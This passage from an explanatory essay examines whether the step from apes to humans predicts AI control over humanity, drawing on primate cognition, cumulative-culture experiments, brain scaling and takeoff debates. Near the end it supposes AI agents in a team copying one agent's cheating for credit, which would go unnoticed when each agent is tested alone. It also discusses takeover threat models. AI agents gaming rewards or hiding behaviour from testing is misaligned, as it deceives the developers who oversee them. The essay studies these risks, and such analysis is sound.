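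Goldfeder and colleagues answered two months later that real brains never have enough time or memory, and can handle only a tiny sliver of the possible problems. The numbers support them. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, so there are 2^1,024 ways to assign a yes-or-no answer to every combination, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these are noise in Kolmogorov's sense, with no rule behind them shorter than the full list of answers, so failing to learn them is hardly a gap in a person's intelligence.

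Hassabis's theoretical argument has the opposite fault. The universality it describes cannot distinguish a human from a machine that nobody would call intelligent, because even a very simple computer can compute anything computable if it has unlimited time and memory. His remark about chess is more useful. Humans were able to build computers that play chess much better than they do.

Whoever is right about the word "general", LeCun's side offers little reassurance about step 3. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to build *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which they define as able to adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and to useful tasks that humans cannot do. A system like that would satisfy step 3 under another name. They expect it to be made up of many specialist parts, but a team of specialists that someone has coordinated well can compete with people just as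 a single mind can. Chollet likewise allows in his 2019 paper that engineers may build systems with a broader scope than human intelligence. If humans are narrow, there may be more room above them. (LeCun has a separate reason for calm, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, discussed in *Do more intelligent species control less intelligent ones?*)

### Building the missing sense

The eight blind people in Thaler and colleagues' experiment are better evidence of human generality than the Moon landings, because each of them learned a new way of perceiving the world within one lifetime, one of them starting at 43. *Compression may be a general tendency of auditory distance judgments* describes a ten-week course that made both sighted and blind people better at judging the size and orientation of objects from echoes, and at finding their way around. Humans can use their hearing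 and their ability to learn to echolocate, even though they did not evolve to do so.

People also build the senses they lack. Engineers have made sonar sets with hundreds of emitters and receivers, whereas a human echolocator has one mouth and two ears. *Bio-Inspired Ionic Sensors* describes artificial sensors modelled on the electric sense of rays. In the table of invented scores, a human with a sonar set, an electric sensor and a map might score 10, 10, 8 and 10. Those scores are at least as high as the bat's and the shark's on every ability, so the human would come first however the abilities were weighted. Real instruments don't yet match animals in every respect, but the example shows how one ability, learning new tasks, can make up for low scores on the others, which the bat's sonar cannot do.

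Chollet replies that tools and cooperation do make people more general, but only incrementally, and that they remain far from universal. This is reasonable as a point about universality, but the ape comparison requires only that one party can acquire the abilities that matter for control if it lacks them.

Sharks show how little a specialist sense may protect an animal from humans. Human activities increasingly threaten sharks and their relatives, according to *Shark preferences*, a 2026 study of how one species responds to electromagnetic fields. People have even used sharks' electric sense against them. *Effects of an Electric Field on White Sharks* reports that researchers have been trying since the 1960s to repel sharks by overloading this sense, and tests one such device. So an animal can be far better than humans at something and still have no control over what humans do to it. This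 is good evidence about senses that evolved for finding prey, but weaker evidence about specialist AI. A program that was superhuman only at finding flaws in software, for example, would have a skill much closer to what control requires, and could do great harm with that skill alone.

### AI with an uneven profile

An AI system has an *uneven profile* if it is far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, described current models this way in a later round of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis. The Decoder reported him as saying that they are strong at code and mathematics, and that seven years earlier he would probably have called them generally intelligent, but that they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the gap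 in producing breakthroughs has closed faster than the gap in learning from experience. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote that AI still struggled with some things people find effortless, including reliably interpreting everyday scenes and using the hands skilfully.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a silly mistake doesn't prove a system isn't really intelligent, though people often treat it as proof. If intelligence consists of many separate abilities, a system that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has revealed only one blind spot, whereas if intelligence were one quantity, the system would have to be well below the human level. Humans have blind spots too. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and a being immune to them might find our errors just as ridiculous. Likewise, an excellent score on an IQ test or a mathematics exam is not evidence of ability at everything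 else.

Uneven profiles also make progress harder to judge. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take up the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people may be caught off guard if they expect AI to behave just like humans before it surpasses them. A system that is superhuman at most things and poor at a few would never pass through a generally humanlike stage.

Kelly's conclusion that an AI takeover is a myth holds only if minds with uneven abilities are harmless. Russell's reply about chimpanzee memory also applies to bats and sharks, since humans cannot match their special senses but still decide what happens to these animals.

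This is evidence only that an uneven AI system could be dangerous, because a lot depends on which of its abilities are weak. Humans have some weak senses but are good at learning, so they could make up for what they lacked. The models that Vinyals described are very skilled at particular kinds of work but weak at learning from experience. If gaining control means handling a long series of situations that nobody has met before, that weakness could prevent it, as poor hearing never did for humans. The weakness would matter less if the developers kept retraining the system on what had happened, or if people working with it did the learning for it.

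The gap may also close. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said gaps in learning were among the things separating current systems from artificial general intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). He thought closing them might take one or two more breakthroughs, and gave a 50% chance of reaching general intelligence within the decade.

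## Why humans, and not other apes, gained control of the planet

Step 2 of the ape comparison explains human control of the planet by the ability of individuals. The rival explanation is *cumulative culture*, meaning knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve until no individual could have invented them alone. Sonar, which lets a person find fish in dark water, is an example. Its inventors relied on mathematics, metalworking and a theory of sound that thousands of people had worked out before them.

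Explanations based on ability and on culture both predict human control of the planet, so that control does little to favour one over the other. More useful evidence comes from cases where one is present without much of the other, such as children too young to have absorbed much culture, animals that copy each other, and people who had modern brains but few tools.

### Knowledge that outlasts its inventors

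Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture evolves, start from the range of places where people live. Local hunting methods, tools and rules about food helped humans settle Arctic coasts and inland deserts. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions an example this school often uses, Robert Burke's 1860 expedition into the Australian interior. The party had camels and plenty of equipment, but Burke and William Wills starved beside Cooper Creek on the way back, on land where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. The explorers had been eating nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and had probably left out steps that the Yandruwandha used to make it safe. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were presumably no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha,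 but lacked their local knowledge.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet because each improvement stays in place and the next person can start from it. Researchers have imitated this in the laboratory with chains of people who each make a paper aeroplane or a basket and pass on what they learned. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of this research, reports that improvements are more likely to build up when people can teach or talk to each other, and in larger or partly connected groups. Participants don't need to understand why a design works, as long as they copy the successful ones. A group can therefore end up with technology that none of its members could explain.

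On a third account, brains and culture evolved together. An animal that learns a lot from others gets more use out of a good memory and sharp reasoning, so natural selection should favour those abilities too. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested this idea by comparing Sumatran orangutans with Bornean ones, which are less sociable in the wild. In zoos, where both live in similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. They were also more cautious and better at holding back an impulse, which might explain their scores without any difference in reasoning. With only two species, any other difference between them could also explain the result.

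### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Tomasello and Esther Herrmann expected young children to be ahead of apes only in the social skills they need to absorb a culture. They thought most other human advantages would come later, from the culture itself. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, young children should instead beat apes by about as much on physical puzzles as on social ones.

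Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, used the Primate Cognition Test Battery, the set of tasks in which researchers later looked for a general factor, to test 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on the tests. These are some of the average scores:

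| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out from a noise where food is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Telling useful tools from useless ones | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| Using a stick to reach food | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The averages fit the prediction well, but the individual tasks fit it less well. One task, copying a solution, accounts for a third of the social score. Without it, children average about 69% on the remaining social tasks and chimpanzees 49%, which cuts the gap from 38 points to 20. On the three physical tasks that required a judgment about causes before acting, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%, a gap nearly as large. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may be special in understanding hidden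 causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

The equal scores on physical tasks are also less informative than they look. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons scored much like apes on the tests, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found the same for ravens on a similar set. Rankings based on other experiments put apes clearly above monkeys, so these tests may be too coarse to detect a difference between a chimpanzee and a child.

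The comparison is even harder to interpret because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The toddlers had already caught up with much older apes, with most of their own mental growth still ahead of them. Tomasello's side would answer that this later growth comes largely from teaching and language, but tests at a single age can't show how much of it does.

### A puzzle box with three stages

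Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tried to observe a ratchet directly. They built a box with a sliding door that released better rewards the further it opened. Pushing the door aside released the first reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to the second, and turning a dial let it slide to the third. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly large and attractive stickers for children aged three and four.

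Four groups of chimpanzees (33 animals) each had the box for 30 hours. One chimpanzee reached the third stage and four others reached the second. Two of the capuchins reached the second stage in 53 hours, and none reached the third. Of 35 children in eight groups, 15 reached the third stage, although each group had the box for only two and a half hours.

The children treated the box as a shared task. They gave each other 23 clear instructions, such as "push that button there", and on 215 occasions gave away stickers they had won. The researchers saw no chimpanzee or monkey teach another or voluntarily give away a reward. All 15 children who reached the third stage had been taught, had received a gift or had mostly copied others, while none of the 11 children without such support got that far. Dean and colleagues also tested explanations based on theft, bullying, neglect of low-ranking inventors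 and satisfaction with small rewards, and found little support for them. They concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity were directly responsible for the human ability to build up culture.

Eight years later, two of the same researchers helped test whether children needed any of this. For *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the box to another 35 children, one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each. Nine of them reached the third stage alone.

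| | In groups (2012) | Alone (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Children tested | 35 | 35 |
| Solved at least the first stage | 27 | 16 |
| Solved all three stages | 15 | 9 |
| Share of those who solved the first stage that went on to solve all three | 56% | 56% |

Company seems to have helped children get started on the box, but those who started alone were just as likely to finish. The results therefore show that social support is useful, but not that children can build up something beyond what one child could invent. Reindl and colleagues point out that researchers use two definitions of cumulative culture. The box results meet only the first, which requires a technique to improve as animals or people pass it on, as when Japanese macaques found better ways to wash food over 60 years. The second also requires the result to be beyond what any individual could invent from scratch, as a bow and arrow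 probably is.

The correction also unexpectedly supports the individual explanation. Working alone, a quarter of the children did in 20 minutes what 32 of 33 chimpanzees failed to do together in 30 hours. But even a child working alone draws on some culture, because British four-year-olds have seen buttons and dials before, and the experimenter had told them that the box held three kinds of sticker.

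Some primatologists doubt the original experiment showed that chimpanzees completely lack the behaviors it tested for. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, Victoria Horner says that chimpanzees can imitate and be generous, and that there are hints of teaching when they crack nuts. She accepts that cumulative culture, if it exists in other species, is extremely rare.

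### Copying what one could not invent

Two studies published in March 2024 tested whether animals can learn from each other what they fail to work out alone. Some researchers had suggested that only humans can. In their view, a chimpanzee that seems to copy a technique has reinvented it, perhaps after others drew its attention to the right place.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put a kind of vending machine in the enclosures of two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open while putting the ball in, and let it close. The machine then released peanuts. For three months, 66 chimpanzees had about 75 balls near each machine, and none solved it. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over the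 next two months, 14 others learned the skill, and each had been close by for at least nine successes before managing it.

The statistical analysis compared the order in which the chimpanzees learned with the record of who had seen what. It found that each success a chimpanzee observed raised its learning rate by at least 46% of the rate for an average animal learning alone. After ten observations, a chimpanzee would be expected to learn at least 5.6 times as fast (1 + 10 × 0.46). The study doesn't show exactly what the chimpanzees copied. They may have learned the actions, or only which objects mattered and where to take them. The researchers had also moved the machine to the wall of the indoor building for the second part, so the training was not the only change. Apes don't learn every skill this way. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone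 tools* reports an exception from the same sanctuary, though that study had only four animals.

The second study, *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), used an animal with a far smaller brain. To reach sugar water in a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then a red one. Three colonies without a trained bee had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours in total, and no bee opened one. Even training was difficult, because bees would not push the blue tab until the researchers temporarily put a reward under it. Then 15 untrained bees each foraged alongside a trained one, and five learned to open the box without ever receiving a reward for the blue tab.

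The five bees that learned the trick had all followed demonstrators that squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned it. The successful bees may therefore have learned by following closely behind, without grasping that there were two steps. Bridges and colleagues also can't rule out that one bee in a million would find the solution alone. Still, the bees without a demonstrator had more time to try than the roughly eight days an average bumblebee spends foraging in its life.

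If bumblebees can learn from others what they don't discover alone, that ability can't be enough to explain why humans control the planet. A ratchet also requires animals to add to what they have learned, and neither experiment showed them adding a third step.

### What is unique about human culture

The anthropologist Thomas Morgan and the biologist Marcus Feldman go further in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024). They compare human culture with animal cultures and with non-genetic inheritance from parent to offspring, and conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain human success. Humpback whale songs, for example, spread between groups and become more complex over time (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). Morgan and Feldman think human culture is special because it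 is open-ended, which means that it can keep expanding without reaching a limit. Whale songs, by contrast, become more complex only as songs. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* similarly contrasts animal cultures, which affect a few activities such as feeding and courtship, with human cultures, which keep taking in new ones.

Calling human culture open-ended is more a description than an explanation. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, offers a possible mechanism by distinguishing two kinds of progress. People can improve a technique that relies on effects they already use, such as by making a better candle. They can also find a new natural effect, such as the glow of a wire carrying a current. Candles can only be improved so far, but each new effect gives people another set of techniques to improve. Derex argues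 that human culture is open-ended because people find new effects. If finding them requires reasoning about causes people can't see, the cultural explanation depends on the abilities of individual minds.

### Did Tasmania lose technology through isolation?

If having more people makes technology grow, a small population might lose some of its technology. Henrich argued in 2004 that this had happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, and they had far fewer kinds of tools than mainlanders. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains in older layers of some Tasmanian sites, but not in layers from about the last 3,500 years.

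In Henrich's model, everyone in a population of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α. Copies also vary, by an amount β, so a few learners may do better than the person they copied. The expected change in average skill per generation is:

change = β(ln N + 0.577) − α

The term ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and it appears because the best result among many attempts is usually better than the best among few. Skill stays level when N equals e^(α/β − 0.577). The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to copy. With invented values, the population needed to keep a skill is:

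α/β = 5: about 80 people

α/β = 7: about 620 people

α/β = 9: about 4,550 people

An island of 4,000 would keep the first two skills and slowly lose the third, while a connected population of 10,000 would keep all three. The islanders would have fewer experts to learn from and fewer chances that someone would improve on an expert, so they would lose the skill even if they were just as intelligent.

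The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that simple tools may have been adequate for Tasmania, and that people may have given up fishing because other food was worth more effort. Some of the mainland's tools may also have spread there only after the sea had risen, in which case the Tasmanians never had them. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, a 2016 review by Krist Vaesen and colleagues, objects to both the assumptions of such models and the archaeological evidence. *Complexity and technological evolution* (2017) questions the wider theory. Researchers often cite studies that count inventions, or that show new inventions growing out of old ones, as evidence that technology becomes more complex, but neither is the same as an increase in complexity.

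Laboratory experiments on group size support Henrich's mechanism, but they can't show that it operated in Tasmania. With one island and several possible causes, the case is suggestive at best. It is clearer why British colonists took control of Tasmania within a few decades of settling there in 1803. They had ships, guns and a state of many millions behind them, and their arrival exposed the islanders to unfamiliar diseases. We don't need to assume that the colonists were born with greater ability than the people they displaced.

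### Three hundred thousand years with similar brains

The human timeline offers a larger comparison of the same kind. People have had brains of about the present size for roughly 300,000 years but have farmed for only about 12,000, or 4% of that time. They have had writing for about 5,000 years, which is less than 2%. Before farming, people lived by hunting and gathering and probably never numbered more than a few million.

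Humans 100,000 years ago had nowhere near as much control over chimpanzees as humans have today. This is a problem for the simplest version of step 2, because if relative ability alone determined control, they should have had about as much. Something other than brains must have changed, and the most obvious candidates are what people knew and how many of them could work together.

The comparison is imperfect because brains also changed somewhat. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz reported in 2018 that the human braincase reached its present rounded shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Even the later date is more than 20,000 years before farming began. Climate may also have contributed to the delay. Richerson, Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the last ice age was too dry and changeable for farming, which would help explain why people in several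 parts of the world began farming within a few thousand years after the ice age ended. Humans also affected other species before they farmed. People had reached Australia by about 50,000 years ago, and most of its largest animals later died out, though researchers dispute how much hunting and climate each contributed.

Defenders of step 2 can also point out that the human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago, so chimpanzees have had as long as humans to build a civilisation and have not done so. Perhaps sufficient ability does lead to control, but only after hundreds of thousands of years. The timeline shows that a clever brain does not bring control quickly and by itself, but a clever brain may still have made the slow process possible.

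### The genius and the network

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace argues for the importance of culture by comparing a Stone Age genius with a person of average intelligence in present-day America. The genius may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the average person can order drinks from across the world. Most of the modern person's power came from the intelligence of the many people who lived in between. Grace writes that human-level intelligence without this inheritance gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". She adds that modern people coordinate in far larger numbers, using banks and instant messages, and that a genius today lives much like everyone else.

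Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, likewise treats human power as a story about networks of brains. He grants a large grain of truth to the view that humans are individually smarter, and lists language, social learning and cooperation as the main differences. But he points out that early humans presumably had a similar potential for science and mathematics and no culture that could teach them. Knowledge and technology then improved each other, as when telescopes led to better physics and physics to better instruments. (He also argues that this step can't be repeated, which *Can the step from ape to human be repeated above the human level?* takes up.)

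Grace varies the culture but keeps the brain the same. A fair test should also compare different brains in the same culture, and psychologists have come close to doing that by raising apes among people.

| | Little accumulated culture | Modern human culture |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Stone Age genius: little power | Average modern person: great power |
| Chimpanzee brain | Wild chimpanzee: little power | Washoe, raised almost like a child: little power |

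Culture made an enormous difference to humans and little to Washoe, the chimpanzee who learned signs from American Sign Language. The brain made an enormous difference among those who grew up with modern culture. Asking which of the two deserves more credit is like asking whether the length or the width of a field contributes more to its area. (The table simplifies, since a Stone Age genius would have had fire and language, and wild chimpanzees have some traditions.)

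The lower row supports the best reply from defenders of the ape comparison, that humans differ from other apes in having minds able to build and use a culture. In *Of apes & men*, Daniel Povinelli (2004) argues that chimpanzees form many ideas about things they can observe, such as faces, fruit and threats, while humans also reason about things nobody can observe, such as forces and beliefs. In one of his experiments, chimpanzees could beg for food from a caretaker with a blindfold over her mouth or one with a blindfold over her eyes. Two-year-old children in a similar test chose the person who could see them, but the chimpanzees did not.

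Povinelli's distinction now looks too sharp. Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues found in 2016 that apes watching a film looked ahead to where a person would mistakenly search for an object, as if they expected the person to act on a false belief. But a difference of degree would be enough for the reply. A culture grows over thousands of generations if each person adds slightly more knowledge than the group loses, and never starts to grow if each adds slightly less. As Bostrom suggested, a modest advantage in individual minds could then produce a vast difference in power.

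Step 2 therefore needs rewording. Individual ability was probably necessary for humans to gain control of the planet, but it was far from sufficient. The relevant ability may also be narrower than general intelligence. It has to include learning from others, and probably also reasoning about hidden causes.

### AI systems as heirs of human culture

The culture explanation weakens step 2, but it can also be used to argue that AI is more dangerous. A machine with a brilliant mind and no culture would be like the Stone Age genius, but developers train language models on a large part of what people have written. In a single training run, these models absorb knowledge that people needed most of 300,000 years to build up. A lack of accumulated knowledge held humans back for most of their history, and AI systems skip that stage. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily beat humans at extracting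 information from the shared stock of knowledge and at coordinating. If so, they are in an even better position to compete than the individual explanation implies.

She also gives reasons why the same explanation might imply a lower risk. Some knowledge isn't in any text, because people learn it by working beside others or because it is built into factories they own, whose workings nobody has fully written down. What a person can do with society's knowledge also depends on being employed, paid, trusted and protected by law, and people may refuse AI systems these things. If a company owns an AI system and keeps the money it earns, the system's work adds to the company's power, not the system's. Whatever AI systems add to society's knowledge is also usually available to people.

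Grace's other argument is about scale. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and adding the mathematician John von Neumann did not reduce it to an afternoon. One system somewhat smarter than a person should not be expected to outdo a whole society. She allowed an exception for problems where progress depends on the few most capable people. If no human can solve a certain mathematics problem, then human society can't either, and the first AI to solve it has surpassed everyone at once. This has now happened with several famous problems. Her argument still applies to projects that need factories, materials and the cooperation of many people. It also says little about large numbers of AI systems working together, as she acknowledges. (The ease of copying AI systems and their speed are subjects for *How AI systems differ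 from a rival species*.)

Human knowledge grew because people learned from one another and kept what they learned. Which argument is stronger depends largely on whether AI systems also do this among themselves or only draw on human knowledge, and no test of a single model measures that. If they only draw on human knowledge, people control much of what goes into it and who may use it. Systems that also build up knowledge and habits among themselves could have a culture that people did not choose and might not notice.

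Habits could spread between AI systems without any accumulation of knowledge. For example, several *agents* (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) might work as a team. If one gets credit for a task by cheating, the others might see the cheat accepted and start cheating too.

If agents that could have cheated all along picked up a readiness to cheat from one another, that would be social transmission but not a ratchet, because they would have learned no new skill. The chimpanzees in Zambia did learn something that none of them had managed alone, and even that falls short of cumulative culture. To find a ratchet among AI systems, researchers would have to look for techniques that improve as agents pass them on, until no agent could have found them alone.

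Cheating that spread this way would be a practical problem even without a ratchet, because a developer who tested one of the agents alone might find it honest and have little warning of how it would behave in a team.

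## Can the step from ape to human be repeated above the human level?

Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks and humans build nuclear reactors, yet their brains have the same basic parts and differ in size by a factor of only three or four. Many defenders of the ape comparison infer that if a modest change in brains brought such large gains, another modest change, this time in a machine, should bring large gains again. AI would then exceed humans by the margin that step 3 requires.

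The inference fails if the gains came from something that can happen only once, such as the start of cumulative culture. It also fails if there is little *headroom*, meaning room to do a task better than the best humans can.

### What the growth of brains shows

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues from the fossil record, starting from the fact that our ancestors' brains grew at all. They grew roughly fourfold over about five million years, though he doesn't claim that a brain four times as large thinks four times as well. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had a brain about as large as an ape's. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if size had been enough, the evolution from *Australopithecus* to humans would probably have taken much less time. He attributes most of the difference to better algorithms, meaning the way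 brains process information.

A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* attributes this high energy use to the brain's large number of neurons, or nerve cells. Energy that goes to the brain can't go to the immune system. In a species near evolutionary balance, the last unit of energy should give the same benefit in either place, because otherwise animals that shifted energy to the better use would leave more offspring.

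Suppose that a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If the animal already thinks as well as it needs to, selection should favour a smaller brain, just as someone whose rooms are bright enough spends less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. But if better thinking would still help the animal a lot, selection should favour a larger brain that uses more than the original 20%. Economists call this the Jevons paradox when people spend more on something because it has become cheaper. Human ancestors' brains grew, so Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms must have made a larger brain more beneficial.

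A small model shows what this rules out. Let a brain that uses energy x do an amount of thinking T = kx, where k is its efficiency, and let each unit of energy cost the animal c. Selection favours the x that makes the benefit of thinking, minus cx, as large as possible. The effect of quadrupling the brain's efficiency depends on how the benefit grows with T:

| Benefit of thinking | Best x | If efficiency quadruples |
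|---|---|---|
| −1/T (levels off fast) | 1/√(kc) | Half the brain, twice the thinking |
| ln T (each doubling is worth the same) | 1/c | Same brain, four times the thinking |
| √T (levels off slowly) | k/(4c²) | Four times the brain, 16 times the thinking |

In this model, better algorithms enlarge the brain only when the benefit of thinking levels off more slowly than a logarithm. But making energy easier to obtain, which lowers c, would enlarge it in every row. If c fell to a sixteenth of its value, the brain in the top row would quadruple without better algorithms. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors overcame a limit on energy that holds back other apes, and cooking is often proposed as the reason. A sixteenfold fall is hard to believe, but a smaller one would still mean that Yudkowsky's explanation accounts for less of the brain's growth.

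His argument is also about *fitness*, or success in leaving offspring. In *New report*, his summary of the paper, Yudkowsky calls the growth of the brain evidence of rising fitness returns, not direct evidence of how intelligence scales with brain size. For a larger brain to increase fitness through intelligence, it has to improve thinking, and better thinking has to lead to more offspring. Either link can be weak. For example, many colleagues of John von Neumann considered him the cleverest person they had met, but he had only one child.

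Fitness can also rise without any improvement in the ability to develop technology. If our ancestors gained mainly by outwitting each other, selection could have enlarged everyone's brain without putting anyone ahead, as trees in a forest grow taller to reach the same light. Their reproductive success never depended on understanding things like electricity. The fossil record therefore can't show how much technology a larger brain brings, or that the gains have run out. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so selection for size has probably been weak in recent times. Larger brains may have stopped improving thought, or better thought may have stopped leading to more children.

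Yudkowsky can firmly reject the claim that further gains in intelligence always take exponentially more hardware, since human ancestors did not need brains a hundred times as large to reach human intelligence. However, AI developers have relied on exponential growth in computing power as well as better algorithms, whereas Yudkowsky expected in 2013 that algorithms would matter more.

### Counting neurons

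Size is a crude measure of a brain because species pack their neurons at very different densities. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted the neurons of an African elephant by turning half of its brain into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei, counting the nuclei in small samples, and doubling the result. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, did the same for a whale. The table adds estimates for whole ape brains from *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*

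| | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | about 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | about 8 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, where they may help control the trunk. Its cortex, the folded outer part of the brain on which planning and reasoning largely depend, has twice the mass of the human cortex but only a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues think the number of cortical neurons is the simplest explanation for human abilities.

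Whales once seemed to refute the idea that neuron numbers determine ability. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014) reported that pilot whales have twice as many neurons as humans in the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, so by that idea they should be cleverer than we are. An earlier count also gave the minke whale 12.8 billion cortical neurons, four times as many as Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues have since found. They suspect that the older counts sampled too little tissue. Their team includes Herculano-Houzel, and they examined half of one animal's brain, so a recount by another group would be valuable, especially of a pilot whale.

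If the counts are right, an average human has about twice as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains. This evidence gives some support to the expectation that more hardware will bring large gains, since doubling ordinary primate tissue might have made much of the difference between chimpanzees and humans. It fits less well with Yudkowsky's view that most of the difference lies in algorithms.

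The number of cortical neurons varies between people by about as much as it differs between humans and chimpanzees. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, describes three studies in which individual counts ranged from 10 to 25 billion, 14.7 to 32 billion, and 7.2 to 14.4 billion. Some of this spread must be counting error. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that even the average for the whole human brain is uncertain, with estimates from 61 to 99 billion. Still, if one person can have twice as many cortical neurons as another and both learn to talk and read, a doubling cannot by itself explain what separates humans from chimpanzees.

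According to Yudkowsky, the correlation between brain size and measured IQ is about 0.3, so brain size accounts for about 9% of the variation in IQ between people, and childhood nutrition may explain part of that. Some people have brains 25% larger than average, and none of them is superintelligent. These figures therefore don't show how much intelligence another doubling in size would add, in a brain or in a machine.

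### What evolution was selecting for

The best-known objection to repeating the step comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who accepts in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that human abilities rose abruptly but denies that this is much evidence about AI. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends on finding fruit and getting along with other chimpanzees, not on technology or science. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at technology could therefore have been available for a long time without being selected. Once selection began to favor abilities that had mattered little before, they could improve very quickly.

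Developers, by contrast, aim for useful AI all along. They will probably adopt each simple improvement soon after it becomes possible, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise much more smoothly. He also points out that evolution cannot look ahead. Much of the benefit of shared knowledge goes to the whole group, while selection acts mainly on individuals, who may gain little from teaching others.

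Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defends this argument with an example in the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A student who has done a lot of physics takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. A graph of the student's algebra would show a sudden jump, although their grasp of physics had not suddenly changed. The student had been learning physics before the jump, rather than learning algebra badly. Quintin Pope likewise argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human jump had causes specific to evolution.

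Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this question in an exchange of messages. Yudkowsky concedes that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for general ability, but he thinks we can still learn from evolution. Natural selection adds genes a few at a time, so if humans became good at so many new things at once, some fairly small change to an ape's brain must be able to produce that result. Such a change would exist whether or not anyone was looking for it, and AI developers could come across a similar one. He adds that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain "tech" but nowhere near 10% of our impact, and that apes can't drive cars even with ten times a human's accident rate.

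The 95% figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and the comparison leaves out the species between apes and modern humans. *Homo erectus* made stone hand axes and spread across much of Africa and Asia, and Neanderthals controlled fire. Those species are extinct, so we see only the two ends of a path that took about six million years when we compare living species. Yudkowsky is right that evolution led from apes to humans who build reactors, but it may have taken many steps.

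Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who wrote *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, gives another reason to expect jumps. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of copying lasts on average for 1/(1 − p) attempts, counting the one that fails:

p = 0.90: 10 attempts

p = 0.95: 20 attempts

p = 0.99: 100 attempts

Small gains in copying accuracy would make culture much more useful, so a species might cross a sharp threshold even if selection had favoured culture from the start. One commenter objects that catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house. A species could therefore cross the threshold for each skill at a different time, and the number of skills it kept could grow smoothly.

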